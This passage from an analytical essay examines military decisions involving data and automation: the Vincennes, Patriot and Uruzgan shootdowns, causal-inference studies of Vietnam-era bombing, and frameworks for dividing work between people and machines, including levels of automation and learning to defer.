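Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, although later summaries sometimes claim that it had and that the crew ignored it. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The transponder code was consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft had used the same mode and sometimes followed airline routes. Fogarty claimed only that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied on Aegis alone.

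Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Crowe thought that was unlikely, since an unidentified aircraft was still approaching the ship and not answering warnings. Crist's view seems more plausible. The captain had already held his fire at 20 miles, against his adviser's recommendation, because he lacked electronic evidence of a fighter. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing could have given him another reason to wait.

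He had about three minutes and 40 seconds to sort this out, from first hearing of the threat to making his decision, and his ship was in a gun battle with small boats throughout. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the desks. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was under less pressure, and its captain judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

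The fault therefore lay mainly in display and interpretation. The correct altitude was available on the ship, but not where the captain was looking. The large screen also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so an aircraft well inside it could look off course. Excess data made this worse, because warnings, gunnery reports and altitudes all had to pass over the same crowded voice circuits. The crew had no direct evidence of the pilot's intentions. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

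### Patriot, 2003

On the Vincennes, people misreported correct data from the computer. In Iraq fifteen years later, crews of the Patriot air-defence system accepted a computer's wrong conclusions. Their missiles shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both of its crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

Patriot's software tracks and classifies objects. In semi-automatic mode a person must order each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it.

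The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Board of Inquiry found that the software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from anywhere in the world, and the jet's flight path met them. The battery queried the jet's transponder and got no answer, probably because the transponder had failed. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The Board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

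Patriot missiles hit the Navy F/A-18 because of a false track, as Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018). Operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, probably an artefact of several radars working close together. A commander ordered launchers brought to readiness but did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, the missiles launched once the launchers were ready.

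The Board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had completed their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly found in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, whereas this war had about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and only nine ballistic missile engagements. Software that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false targets for every nine real ones.

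In the Tornado case, the crew lacked data from a working transponder or a link to other radars, either of which could have saved the aircraft. In both shootdowns, engineers had also built a faulty interpretation into the software before the war, and the display presented it as a finding. Experiments on automation bias examine how readily people accept such findings. Excess data contributed little to the shootdowns, although too many radars in one place may have created the false track.

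### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010 US helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying civilians in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan. An American count found 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including two small boys. A Predator drone had been watching the vehicles for hours. Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's inquiry, which collected transcripts showing how reports of children in the drone's video were handled before the strike.

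1. The drone's video went to its crew at an air base in Nevada and to analysts in Florida, known as screeners.
2. The screeners typed what they saw into a chat room, which the crew in Nevada read.
3. The crew passed on a spoken version by radio to an air controller with US special forces on the ground in Afghanistan.
4. The special forces commander used those reports to decide on a strike, and the helicopters carried it out.

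The screeners typed that they could see at least one child. The drone crew saw the message and disputed it. One man doubted that children would be out at that hour, and another complained that screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The crew later told the air controller about two possible children. He asked whether they meant teenagers or toddlers, and they settled on adolescents. The controller answered that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. By the time the helicopters attacked, the people in the convoy were being described as "military-aged males".

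The drone crew interpreted other evidence in the same way. US forces had intercepted radio talk of Taliban fighters gathering nearby, and the crew thought the convoy was part of that gathering. When the passengers stopped to pray, the crew treated it as another sign that they were Taliban, though Afghan civilians pray about as often, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The vehicles later turned away, and were about 12 kilometres from the American soldiers when the helicopters fired.

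McHale concluded that the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He blamed the drone crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting and command posts that had failed to analyse the evidence for the commander.

The New York Times reported in 2011 that military officials blamed the failure on information overload, since the crew had been handling video, chat and radio at the same time. That may explain why nobody went back to the first report, but the transcripts suggest that interpretation was the bigger problem. The crew noticed the evidence against an attack and gradually played it down. Missing data made this easier, because the video was not sharp enough to show a person's age or whether he was holding a rifle. Relaying the information made the failure worse, because each person passed on a conclusion without the doubt that came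 with it.

### Narrow questions and quick feedback

Data helped most when people used it to answer a narrow question and soon learned whether they were right. A pilot using Link 16 wanted to know where the other aircraft were, and one who acted on a wrong position could find out within minutes and fly again. The Vincennes crew also had good data on position and height, but they needed to know what a silent pilot intended, which no radar could measure. The drone crew in Nevada had a similar problem, and both crews got their first clear feedback after the missiles hit.

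A narrow question with a definite answer is not enough. Patriot crews had to judge whether an object was a missile, but they met very few real missiles and had hardly practised on false ones, so they had little chance to learn when the software was wrong. The Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States used to score the security of villages in Vietnam, addressed a broad question, and feedback was slow.

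This pattern rests on a biased sample of cases. The successes come from exercises, where the organisers know who is on which side, while the failures come from wars and are well documented because their outcomes were bad enough to prompt inquiries. There is no inquiry when a drone crew sees a child on the video and calls off the attack, so these cases can show how data fails in war but not how often.

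## When does a correlation show what an action will cause?

South Vietnamese villages that the United States bombed heavily tended to have a strong insurgent presence afterwards. A staff officer could take this as proof that bombing backfires, or as a sign that planners were choosing the right villages. The records fit both explanations, but the officer would have reason to stop the bombing under the first and continue it under the second.

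The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes observing an event from making it happen. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y when someone observes X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. For example, heavy radio traffic at an enemy headquarters may often precede an offensive, so P(offensive | heavy traffic) is high. If a deception team floods the same frequencies with fake messages, the traffic rises but an offensive becomes no more likely.

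The causal effect of an action X on an outcome Y is the difference between P(Y | do(X)) and P(Y | do(not X)). Software that learns patterns from past records ordinarily estimates P(Y | X), the probability of Y when X is observed, which is enough for many staff jobs. For example, a medical planner can place surgeons near the likely site of the next attack knowing only where attacks tend to happen, but a commander who wants to prevent the attack needs to know how her action would change the probability of it.

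### Patrols that seem to cause attacks

Suppose a headquarters has one month of records for 200 districts. Half the districts had many attacks the month before and half had few, and commanders sent most of their patrols to the more dangerous half.

| Districts | Attacked, with patrols | Attacked, without patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous the month before | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Quiet the month before | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
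| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Attacks were rarer where patrols went, both among dangerous districts and among quiet ones. When all districts are combined, attacks were more common where patrols went, which makes patrols look harmful. The combined figures mislead because 80 of the 100 patrolled districts were already dangerous, compared with 20 of the 100 unpatrolled ones. Prior danger is a confounder because it made both patrols and attacks more likely.

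If prior danger is the only confounder, the adjustment formula recovers the effect. With Z for the confounder, it is:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

The formula weights the attack rate in each group by that group's share of all districts, which here is one half. With patrols everywhere, the expected rate is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5, or 22.5 per cent. With no patrols, it is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10, or 35 per cent. Patrols therefore lower the rate by 12.5 percentage points. The bottom row of the table averages the same rates with different weights, 80 to 20 for patrolled districts and 20 to 80 for unpatrolled districts.

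The formula works only if Z covers every confounder, which the records can't confirm. If commanders also sent patrols in response to informants' tips that nobody recorded, the patrolled districts were in more danger than the table shows, so the formula understates how much good the patrols did. Each group also has to include some districts with patrols and some without, or one of the rates will be missing.

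The order of events matters too. Suppose instead that commanders assigned patrols by lot, and that the staff rated each district's danger after the patrols had begun. The patrols might have made districts more dangerous by giving insurgents targets. The table could contain the same numbers, but now the bottom row would be the right one, and patrols would raise the attack rate by 13 points. No calculation on the table can distinguish these two situations. Someone has to know how commanders assigned the patrols and when the staff rated the districts.

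### Selection and feedback

Records can also mislead when an earlier decision determined which cases they include. Suppose software scores 1,000 buildings as possible weapons stores, aircraft strike the 50 with the highest scores, and soldiers searching the rubble find weapons in 40. The staff then know that 80 per cent of the strikes hit a real store, but not how many of the other 950 buildings were stores, because nobody searched those. If engineers retrain the software on the 50 searched buildings, it will learn only from buildings it had already scored highly.

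Each strike also changes the data that arrive next. Insurgents who lose a weapons store may move the others into homes, so the old pattern leads to empty buildings. A strike may also anger neighbours into joining the insurgency, and the rise in attacks may then lead to more strikes. The software would then seem accurate because attacks would keep occurring where it predicted them, even if the strikes were causing some of those attacks. Something similar happened in Vietnam.

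### How the Hamlet Evaluation System graded a hamlet

The United States and South Vietnam began the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to track who controlled the countryside. At first, American district advisers graded each hamlet from A to E by their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that these grades did not always match actual conditions, so the United States hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective measure. For *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017), Dell and Querubin reconstructed the new version from uncatalogued documents and old computer tapes.

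From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly. They worked with South Vietnamese officials, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. The typical district had 36 hamlets. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, compare the adviser's problem to that of a sheriff in a small American county working out which neighbourhoods are dangerous.

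A mainframe computer then turned the answers into a grade:

1. The program grouped most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it started by giving the five grades, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), an equal probability of 20 per cent.
2. It revised those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer, using tables of how likely a hamlet of each grade was to produce that answer.
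3. It gave an A five points, a B four and so on down to one for an E, and calculated the hamlet's expected points.
4. It rounded the result to the nearest whole number.
5. It combined the rounded topic scores two or three at a time until a single overall grade remained. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down.

Suppose an adviser reports that no armed insurgents entered a hamlet that month. If 90 per cent of A hamlets would produce this answer, along with 80 per cent of Bs, 50 per cent of Cs, 30 per cent of Ds and 10 per cent of Es, the expected points are:

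(5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) ≈ 3.8

That rounds to 4, a B, though the other answers on the topic could still change it.

The procedure was systematic, but it relied on guesses. For one topic, the designers surveyed field officers to get the probabilities. The officers' answers varied widely, and the designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest. The program could also count the same evidence twice, because some questions belonged to several topics and several answers could come from a single rumour.

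### From grade to bombing

Planners could overrule the system's advice. Declassified Air Force histories list hamlet security as one consideration in planning air strikes, along with enemy movements, the positions of friendly troops and the aims for the region. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to current intelligence, and corps commanders planned most attacks in advance under a quota. Planners once had to answer detailed questions before allocating a flight, but the military cut that process back as the air war grew, so a ready-made grade must have been convenient.

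Dell and Querubin found that a hamlet's grade affected its chance of coming under air or artillery fire at most grade boundaries. Hamlets that barely earned an A had about a 5 per cent chance in a given month, while those that barely missed one had a 10 per cent chance. The gap was also about 5 percentage points between B and C, close to zero between C and D, and nearly 20 points between D and E.

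### An experiment made by rounding

These boundaries gave Dell and Querubin something close to an experiment. In a simplified system with two topics, two hamlets might both score 4.7 on the first topic. On the second, one scores 4.49, which rounds to 4, and the other scores 4.50, which rounds to 5. The hamlet with 4.49 gets a B overall and the other gets an A, although conditions in the two are almost identical. Planners saw only the letter, because the mainframe never printed the decimals. If hamlets just below the line then suffer more bombing and end up less secure than those just above it, the bombing is the most likely reason. Statisticians call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

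Falling just below a grade threshold raised the share of months with air or artillery fire near homes by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, compared with an average of 28 per cent. In a 1969 pilot, the program calculated grades but officials did not circulate them, and falling below a threshold made no detectable difference to bombing. The later increase therefore probably came from planners using the grades.

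Dell and Querubin then used the effect of the grade to estimate the effect of the bombing. They used a statistical summary of the security questions to estimate the probability that each hamlet belonged to the more secure of two groups. By their estimates, falling just below a threshold lowered that probability by about 3.6 points in the next quarter and raised bombing by 5.4 points. Each additional point of bombing therefore lowered the probability by about 0.67 points (3.6 ÷ 5.4), so going from no bombing to the average level of 28 per cent would lower it by about 19 points.

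They made the same calculation for bombing during the rest of the American involvement. The table compares the average level of bombing with no bombing. The Viet Cong were the communist insurgents in the South.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| A Viet Cong guerrilla squad is active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| The Viet Cong's political branch is active | 25% | +25 points |
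| The Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| The village government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Children have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

The guerrilla squads were made up of local people, so insurgents moving in from elsewhere can't explain their growth. But the margins of error are wide. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the squads runs from about 5 points to 49, and the interval for attacks includes zero.

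These figures measure the effect of bombing only if three conditions hold. First, the grade must have changed bombing by enough to detect, and it did. Second, hamlets on either side of a threshold must otherwise have been alike. Dell and Querubin found them similar on nearly all the earlier characteristics they checked, and advisers could hardly have moved a favoured hamlet across a threshold, because the probabilities were secret. Third, the grade must have affected hamlets only through bombing. Dell and Querubin found no jump at the thresholds in ground operations, naval attacks, self-defence forces or development teams, but artillery may account for part of the effect, because the system recorded shelling and air strikes together.

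The results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade. If planners had detailed intelligence about a valuable target in a hamlet, they would have bombed it whatever its grade, and the study can't measure what those strikes achieved. About 81 per cent of the observations come from the boundaries between A and B or between B and C, so the evidence is mostly about fairly secure places, which probably had fewer insurgents to hit.

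Bombing made a hamlet less secure, advisers recorded the decline, the program lowered the hamlet's next grade, and planners bombed it more. Because of this feedback, a single accident of rounding kept affecting how much bombing a hamlet received until the American withdrawal.

Ordinary regression, which doesn't use the thresholds, gave similar estimates. Dell and Querubin suggest that biases in opposite directions may have cancelled out, or that the two methods measure effects on different hamlets. Confounding is a reason to doubt a correlation, but it doesn't prove it wrong. An analyst who ran that regression in 1971 might have got roughly the right answer without any good way to show a sceptical general that it was right.

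### An earlier study of the same bombing

Kocher and colleagues had already concluded that the bombing helped the Viet Cong. They used data on more than 10,000 hamlets from the second half of 1969, before planners received the new grades, and counted the bombing missions that struck within two kilometres of each hamlet. Hamlets under full insurgent control were bombed about ten times as often as those under full government control, so a raw comparison would have badly confounded the effect of bombing with that of existing insurgent control.

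They therefore began by comparing hamlets that had the same rating in July. Among hamlets under full insurgent control that month, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still under it in December, compared with 51 per cent of the rest. The pattern held when they allowed for the state of the surrounding district, and when they matched bombed hamlets with similar ones that were not bombed.

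Matching follows the same logic as the adjustment formula and fails in the same way if a confounder is missing, as Kocher and colleagues acknowledge. They worry most about ground operations, for which they had no measure. They tried to get around the problem by using each hamlet's ratings in July and August to predict its bombing in September, while holding its September rating constant. This works only if, given the September rating, conditions in the summer affected conditions in December only through the bombing.

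Dell and Querubin think this assumption is unlikely to hold, and they are probably right. An insurgent network that was strong in July could lie low in September and return by December, with or without bombing. A statistical test found no conflict between the July and August ratings, but such a test can miss a flaw that both ratings share.

Dell and Querubin's design is more convincing. The older study is still useful because it includes 709 hamlets under full insurgent control, and the rounding thresholds provide little evidence about such places. Both studies take most of their outcomes from the Hamlet Evaluation System, which critics have said since the war exaggerated American progress. If advisers inflated every grade equally, that would not create a difference between bombed and unbombed hamlets. Dell and Querubin also found similar patterns in military records and opinion surveys.

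The two studies do not show that attacks on populated areas always backfire. Both discuss Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, which found that Russian shelling of villages reduced insurgent attacks. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen insurgents were organised more locally, so villagers could put more pressure on them. They also point out that attacks are a poor measure of control, because insurgents have little need to attack a village they already hold.

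### Hunter and Bowen's argument

If software can so easily mistake a correlation for an effect, perhaps people should make all the causal judgements. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue more generally that command should stay in human hands because machine learning uses the wrong kind of logic.

Deduction applies a general rule to a particular case, and induction draws a general rule from many cases. Abduction starts from a few telling facts and looks for an explanation. *Awareness* gives the examples of a doctor diagnosing a patient and a detective investigating a crime. An officer reasons this way when he sees an empty market at noon and suspects that someone has warned the villagers of an ambush. An analyst does the same when she wonders whether unrecorded tips explain where the patrols went.

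Hunter and Bowen's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. War demands decisions based on abductive logic.
2. Machine learning relies on inductive logic.
3. Neither kind of logic can replace the other.
4. Therefore, more data or computing power will not overcome the limits of machine learning in command, whether tactical or strategic.

The first premise fits some decisions better than others. Working out why a market is empty takes an explanation, while forecasting next week's fuel consumption mostly takes past figures. Hunter and Bowen draw heavily on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who treated tactics as an art. According to *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, his contemporary Antoine-Henri Jomini took a more probabilistic approach, which US doctrine tends to follow. In a passage quoted in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, Hunter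 and Bowen make a milder claim than the premise. They say command decisions need "multiple kinds of logical inference" and the judgement to know when to use each. On that view, inductive software could still do part of the work.

The second premise is disputed. *The Incalculability of the Generated Text* reports the theorist Luciana Parisi's claim that current machine learning relies on abduction as well as induction. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how a model is trained with how it is used. Engineers train a model inductively, by fitting it to past examples, but that doesn't determine what the trained model can do with a new case. Even the Hamlet Evaluation System inferred a hidden condition from visible signs, much as a doctor does. But it could choose only among the five conditions its designers had listed, so it could never have proposed that bombing was making a hamlet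 less secure. A language model can propose an explanation that nobody listed in advance, although judging whether the explanation is true is harder.

The third premise looks weakest in fields where people can check answers easily. *LLMs for theory-building*, a post in a personal newsletter, argues that a model can imitate abduction by making many guesses and testing each one. It quotes mathematicians commenting on the 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematicians suggest that AI systems may have an edge because they can explore unpromising ideas for longer, but add that this is not yet reliably true. Programmers can test a guess by running the code, but commanders can't test theirs by rerunning a war, and Dell and Querubin's check on the bombing came about 45 years too late to help anyone. So the substitution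 may well fail in war, but because of a lack of feedback rather than a barrier between two kinds of logic.

The conclusion is partly right, for a reason that doesn't depend on abduction. If the headquarters had records for 200 million districts, gathered in the same way, they would still show attacks in 33 per cent of the patrolled districts and 20 per cent of the others. More data of the same kind makes a confounded estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an apocryphal story in which officials fed their data on Vietnam into a computer, asked when they would win, and got the answer "You won in 1965". A different kind of data can solve the problem, such as records from a lottery or an arbitrary rounding rule, and software can analyse those as well as a person can.

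In their notes, Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof about the card game Magic: The Gathering to show that even games can be this complex. But people can't solve such problems in every case either, as far as anyone knows, and a commander needs only a good enough answer to the case she faces.

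### Language models and people as judges of causes

Hunter and Bowen wrote in 2023, and scores from that period are weak evidence about the language models that armed forces are now buying. Military Strategy Magazine describes more recent experiments at the US Army War College with staff officers from US Army Northern Command. The models could not calculate reliably, really reason about geography, or dependably remember anything beyond the text they could take in at once. These are serious faults in a planning aid, but none of them is specifically a failure to tell causes from correlations. Connecting a model to a calculator and a database would probably reduce the calculation and memory faults.

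Causal reasoning is hard to test. A model that answers the patrol problem correctly may have been trained on a similar one from a textbook, since examples of this kind are common in statistics courses. A puzzle that lists every relevant variable also leaves out the hardest step, which is thinking of a variable that nobody recorded. A more informative test would be to give a model the ordinary records of some past action, ask for the effect, and compare its answer with the result of a randomised trial that was not in its training data.

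People judge causes badly too, as the history of the bombing shows. McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, expected reprisal bombing to deter guerrillas by raising the penalty for rebellion, but he also told President Johnson that the policy would be worth it even if it failed. When heavy firepower did not end the war quickly, the military establishment argued that it was effective but they had not used enough, a belief that evidence could hardly have counted against. Kocher and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that armed forces can accurately predict what attacks on civilians will do.

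Other people predicted the result correctly. The Marine Corps' 1962 manual held that firepower alone would not defeat an insurgency, and sceptics warned that bombing would turn grieving villagers into recruits. They reasoned about how villagers would react, without using a score. Human judgement therefore produced both the right theory and the wrong one, and the people in charge mostly acted on the wrong one. Being human does little to qualify someone to judge causes. Local knowledge helps more, because an officer may know about the informants' tips that never reached the database.

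Software can make that knowledge easier to use. The foreword to Pfaff (2026), *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, recommends systems that "expose uncertainty" and "encourage critical inquiry" rather than replace military judgement with faster computation. A program that recommends patrols could list the confounders it adjusted for, so the officer could see that the tips were not among them.

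Commanders can also collect better data by assigning some patrols at random. If 30 districts have an equal claim to patrols and a brigade can cover only 15, the commander could choose among them by lot. Repeating the draw each month would gradually build up a fair comparison between districts with and without patrols. Dell and Querubin point out that allocating bombs at random would be unethical, but choosing patrols this way would do little harm, because half of the districts would have gone without them anyway.

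## How can the work be divided between people and machines?

A program can compare 200 districts faster than an officer can read their names, but the officer may know about an informant's tip that never reached the database. Engineers and psychologists have proposed rules for dividing work between people and machines since 1951. The earliest rule was based on a comparison of human and machine skills. Later ones cover how much authority a machine should have, which stages of a task it should do, and which individual cases it should hand to a person.

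### Fitts's list

In 1951 a team led by the psychologist Paul Fitts wrote a report on air traffic control that listed what people and the machines of the day each did better.

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
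| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who follows Fitts's list breaks a job into tasks and gives each one to people or machines, whichever do it better. Some entries are out of date. Computers can now recognise patterns in images and store more information than any person can, and machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, which Fitts's team counted as a human strength.

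To use an updated list, designers would still need to know how well people and machines perform each task under the conditions of a new system. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 1985 assessment that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". They think this assessment has proved correct so far.

Even with perfect data, a task should sometimes go to the weaker performer, because the stronger one has limited time. Suppose an officer is better than the software both at writing supply orders and at judging the danger to civilians, but has only one hour. She should spend it where her advantage matters most, which probably means judging the danger to civilians and leaving the supply orders to the software.

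### Ten levels of authority

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and in 1978 they proposed a scale for how much authority a computer has. In its later, standard form, the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
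5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It acts without involving the person at all.

On this scale, a Patriot battery operates at level 5 in semi-automatic mode and at about level 6 in automatic mode.

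But the scale doesn't specify which level a designer should choose, or measure how carefully the person decides. An artillery targeter who clicks "accept" every few seconds and a commander who studies a proposed strike for a day are both at level 5, so the level doesn't show whether a strike is under meaningful human control.

Some practitioners have found the levels too simple. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had based their rules for pilots on a fixed sequence of levels. Several airlines later dropped those rules because pilots can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids in many combinations with no natural order.

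### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with part of this problem by dividing a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation:

- **Information acquisition** means collecting and filtering data, such as discarding drone footage that shows no vehicles.
- **Information analysis** means working out what the data show, such as that a vehicle is a rocket launcher.
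- **Decision selection** means choosing what to do, such as strike the launcher with a particular battery.
- **Action implementation** means carrying out the choice, such as sending the coordinates to the guns.

Maven could be highly automated when it searches images, less automated when it helps people choose a target, and highly automated again when it sends the approved order.

Under this model, designers first judge a proposed division by its effects on people. *Designing automation for human use* covers four of these effects: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to come next), complacency and loss of skill. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

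*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested one way to divide the work by stage. A computer found and identified targets, while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when the work was divided this way than under full automation. This suggests they stayed more alert, but it doesn't show that they would choose better targets.

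### What happens when the automation fails

The stages are useful for design only if researchers know how automating each one affects people. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments. It examined the degree of automation, or how much of a task a machine does, counting both the stages it covers and its authority in each.

More automation went with better performance and a lighter workload while the machine worked, but with worse performance once it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this result to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder.

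Few of the experimenters had published the size of the effects they found, so Onnasch's team ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same order).

| Relation between degree of automation and | All available experiments | Experiments in which automation moved from analysing to choosing |
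|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

Situation awareness also fell as automation increased, with an average tau of −0.29. The team suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation and can take over more easily. If so, software that labels a vehicle as a launcher harms its users' readiness to take over less than software that also tells them what to do.

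There is only thin evidence that the step from analysing to choosing is a sharp boundary, though the figure of −0.90 has made it look like one. Six experiments crossed that boundary, and apparently only two of them measured how people performed after a breakdown. Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both.

The meta-analysis also covered only breakdowns in which the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. A headquarters may more often face software that keeps running but gives bad advice, and experiments on joint performance test that situation more directly.

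Jamieson and Skraaning's main criticism is that 14 of the 18 experiments used only students. Of the other four, only one measured performance after a breakdown. Its participants were air traffic controllers, and more automation had no significant effect on them. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators became more aware of the situation as automation increased.

Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis had too few professionals, but they dispute the nuclear study because the failure was in a plant valve while the software that helped the operators kept working, so a good result was unsurprising. The study also did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings did support the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

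Wickens and colleagues are right that the nuclear study was a poor test of the opposite view, but its flaws don't confirm their own. The trade-off is well supported for students doing laboratory tasks and plausible for a military staff, though nobody has shown how large it would be for a staff.

### Designing for interdependence

Matthew Johnson and colleagues, in *Coactive Design* (2014), started from a different idea. They argued that people and robots often need to work on the same task together, so a designer should plan how each will support the other. The method has four main steps:

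1. List the abilities that each task requires.
2. For each person or machine that could do the task, record whether it can do so reliably, unreliably, only with help, or not at all.
3. Record whether another member of the team could make the work faster or more reliable, or must help for it to succeed.
4. Build in whatever the members need in order to give and receive that help.

For the last step, Johnson and colleagues require that each member be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary. A planner using scheduling software, for example, should be able to see why the software assigned a tanker aircraft to a flight, anticipate what will change if the tanker breaks down, and tell the software to keep a certain flight whatever happens.

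Their team used the method in a US government contest for simulated disaster-response robots and finished first of 26. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the team's success came from the method and how much from the skill of its engineers.

The method helps people find weak links between a person and a machine, but it doesn't determine who should make the final decision when both can do a task but disagree. It can also add to information overload. A planner who could observe everything the scheduling software did for 500 flights would have more to read than before she had the software.

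### Prediction and judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), divide decisions by the kind of thinking they require. Prediction uses available information to fill in what is missing, such as where a launcher will be tomorrow. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as how much danger to a nearby family is acceptable to destroy the launcher.

The distinction between prediction and judgement matches the two parts of an expected utility calculation. A commander deciding which river crossing to defend has to predict the chance of an attack at each one and judge how bad it would be to lose it. Machine learning can make the predictions better and easier to produce, but someone still has to make the judgements. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make human judgement more important in war.

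They sort tasks by the quality of the data and by how clear the aims are.

| | Good data | Poor data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Automate the decision | Automating would be premature |
| **Unclear or disputed aims** | The machine predicts and people judge | People decide |

The top right box is the dangerous one because, when everyone agrees on the aim, a task can look ready for automation even though the machine has too little reliable information to do it well.

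How decisions are divided between people and machines depends on what counts as good data. Accurate records of past patrols may be good enough to forecast attacks but useless for predicting the effect of another patrol, because of confounding.

Prediction and judgement can also be hard to separate in practice. Software that flags possible launchers needs a probability threshold. If engineers set it at 30 per cent, they have in effect decided that missing a launcher is worse than flagging a lorry. An analyst who sees only the flags may take them as pure predictions, although they also reflect the engineers' judgement.

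### Learning when to hand over a case

All these frameworks divide work by type of task. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) instead divide it case by case, training software to decide some cases and pass the rest to a person.

Let *x* be what the software knows about a case, *Y* the true answer and *M* the person's answer. If the only aim is to make as few errors as possible, the software should defer when:

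max_y P(Y = y | x)  ≤  P(M = Y | x)

The left side is the probability that the software's best answer is right. The right side is the probability that the person will be right in a case like this one. Suppose the software gives a 70 per cent chance that a vehicle is a launcher and a 30 per cent chance that it is a lorry. If analysts are right about 85 per cent of similar images, the software should defer to the analyst. If the images come from a night camera and analysts are right about only 65 per cent of them, the software's answer should be used, even though its probability of being right is still 70 per cent.

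The rule can account for the person's time. If saving an analyst's time is worth a 10-percentage-point increase in the error rate, the software should defer to her only when she is at least 10 points more likely than the software to be right.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the rule for deferring to a person together, so that training can focus on the cases people find hard. In one test, they used only 2,000 training images and a simulated expert that could recognise five of the ten types of object. The combined system was right 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.3 per cent when they trained the two parts separately.

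The rule makes strong assumptions about human error:

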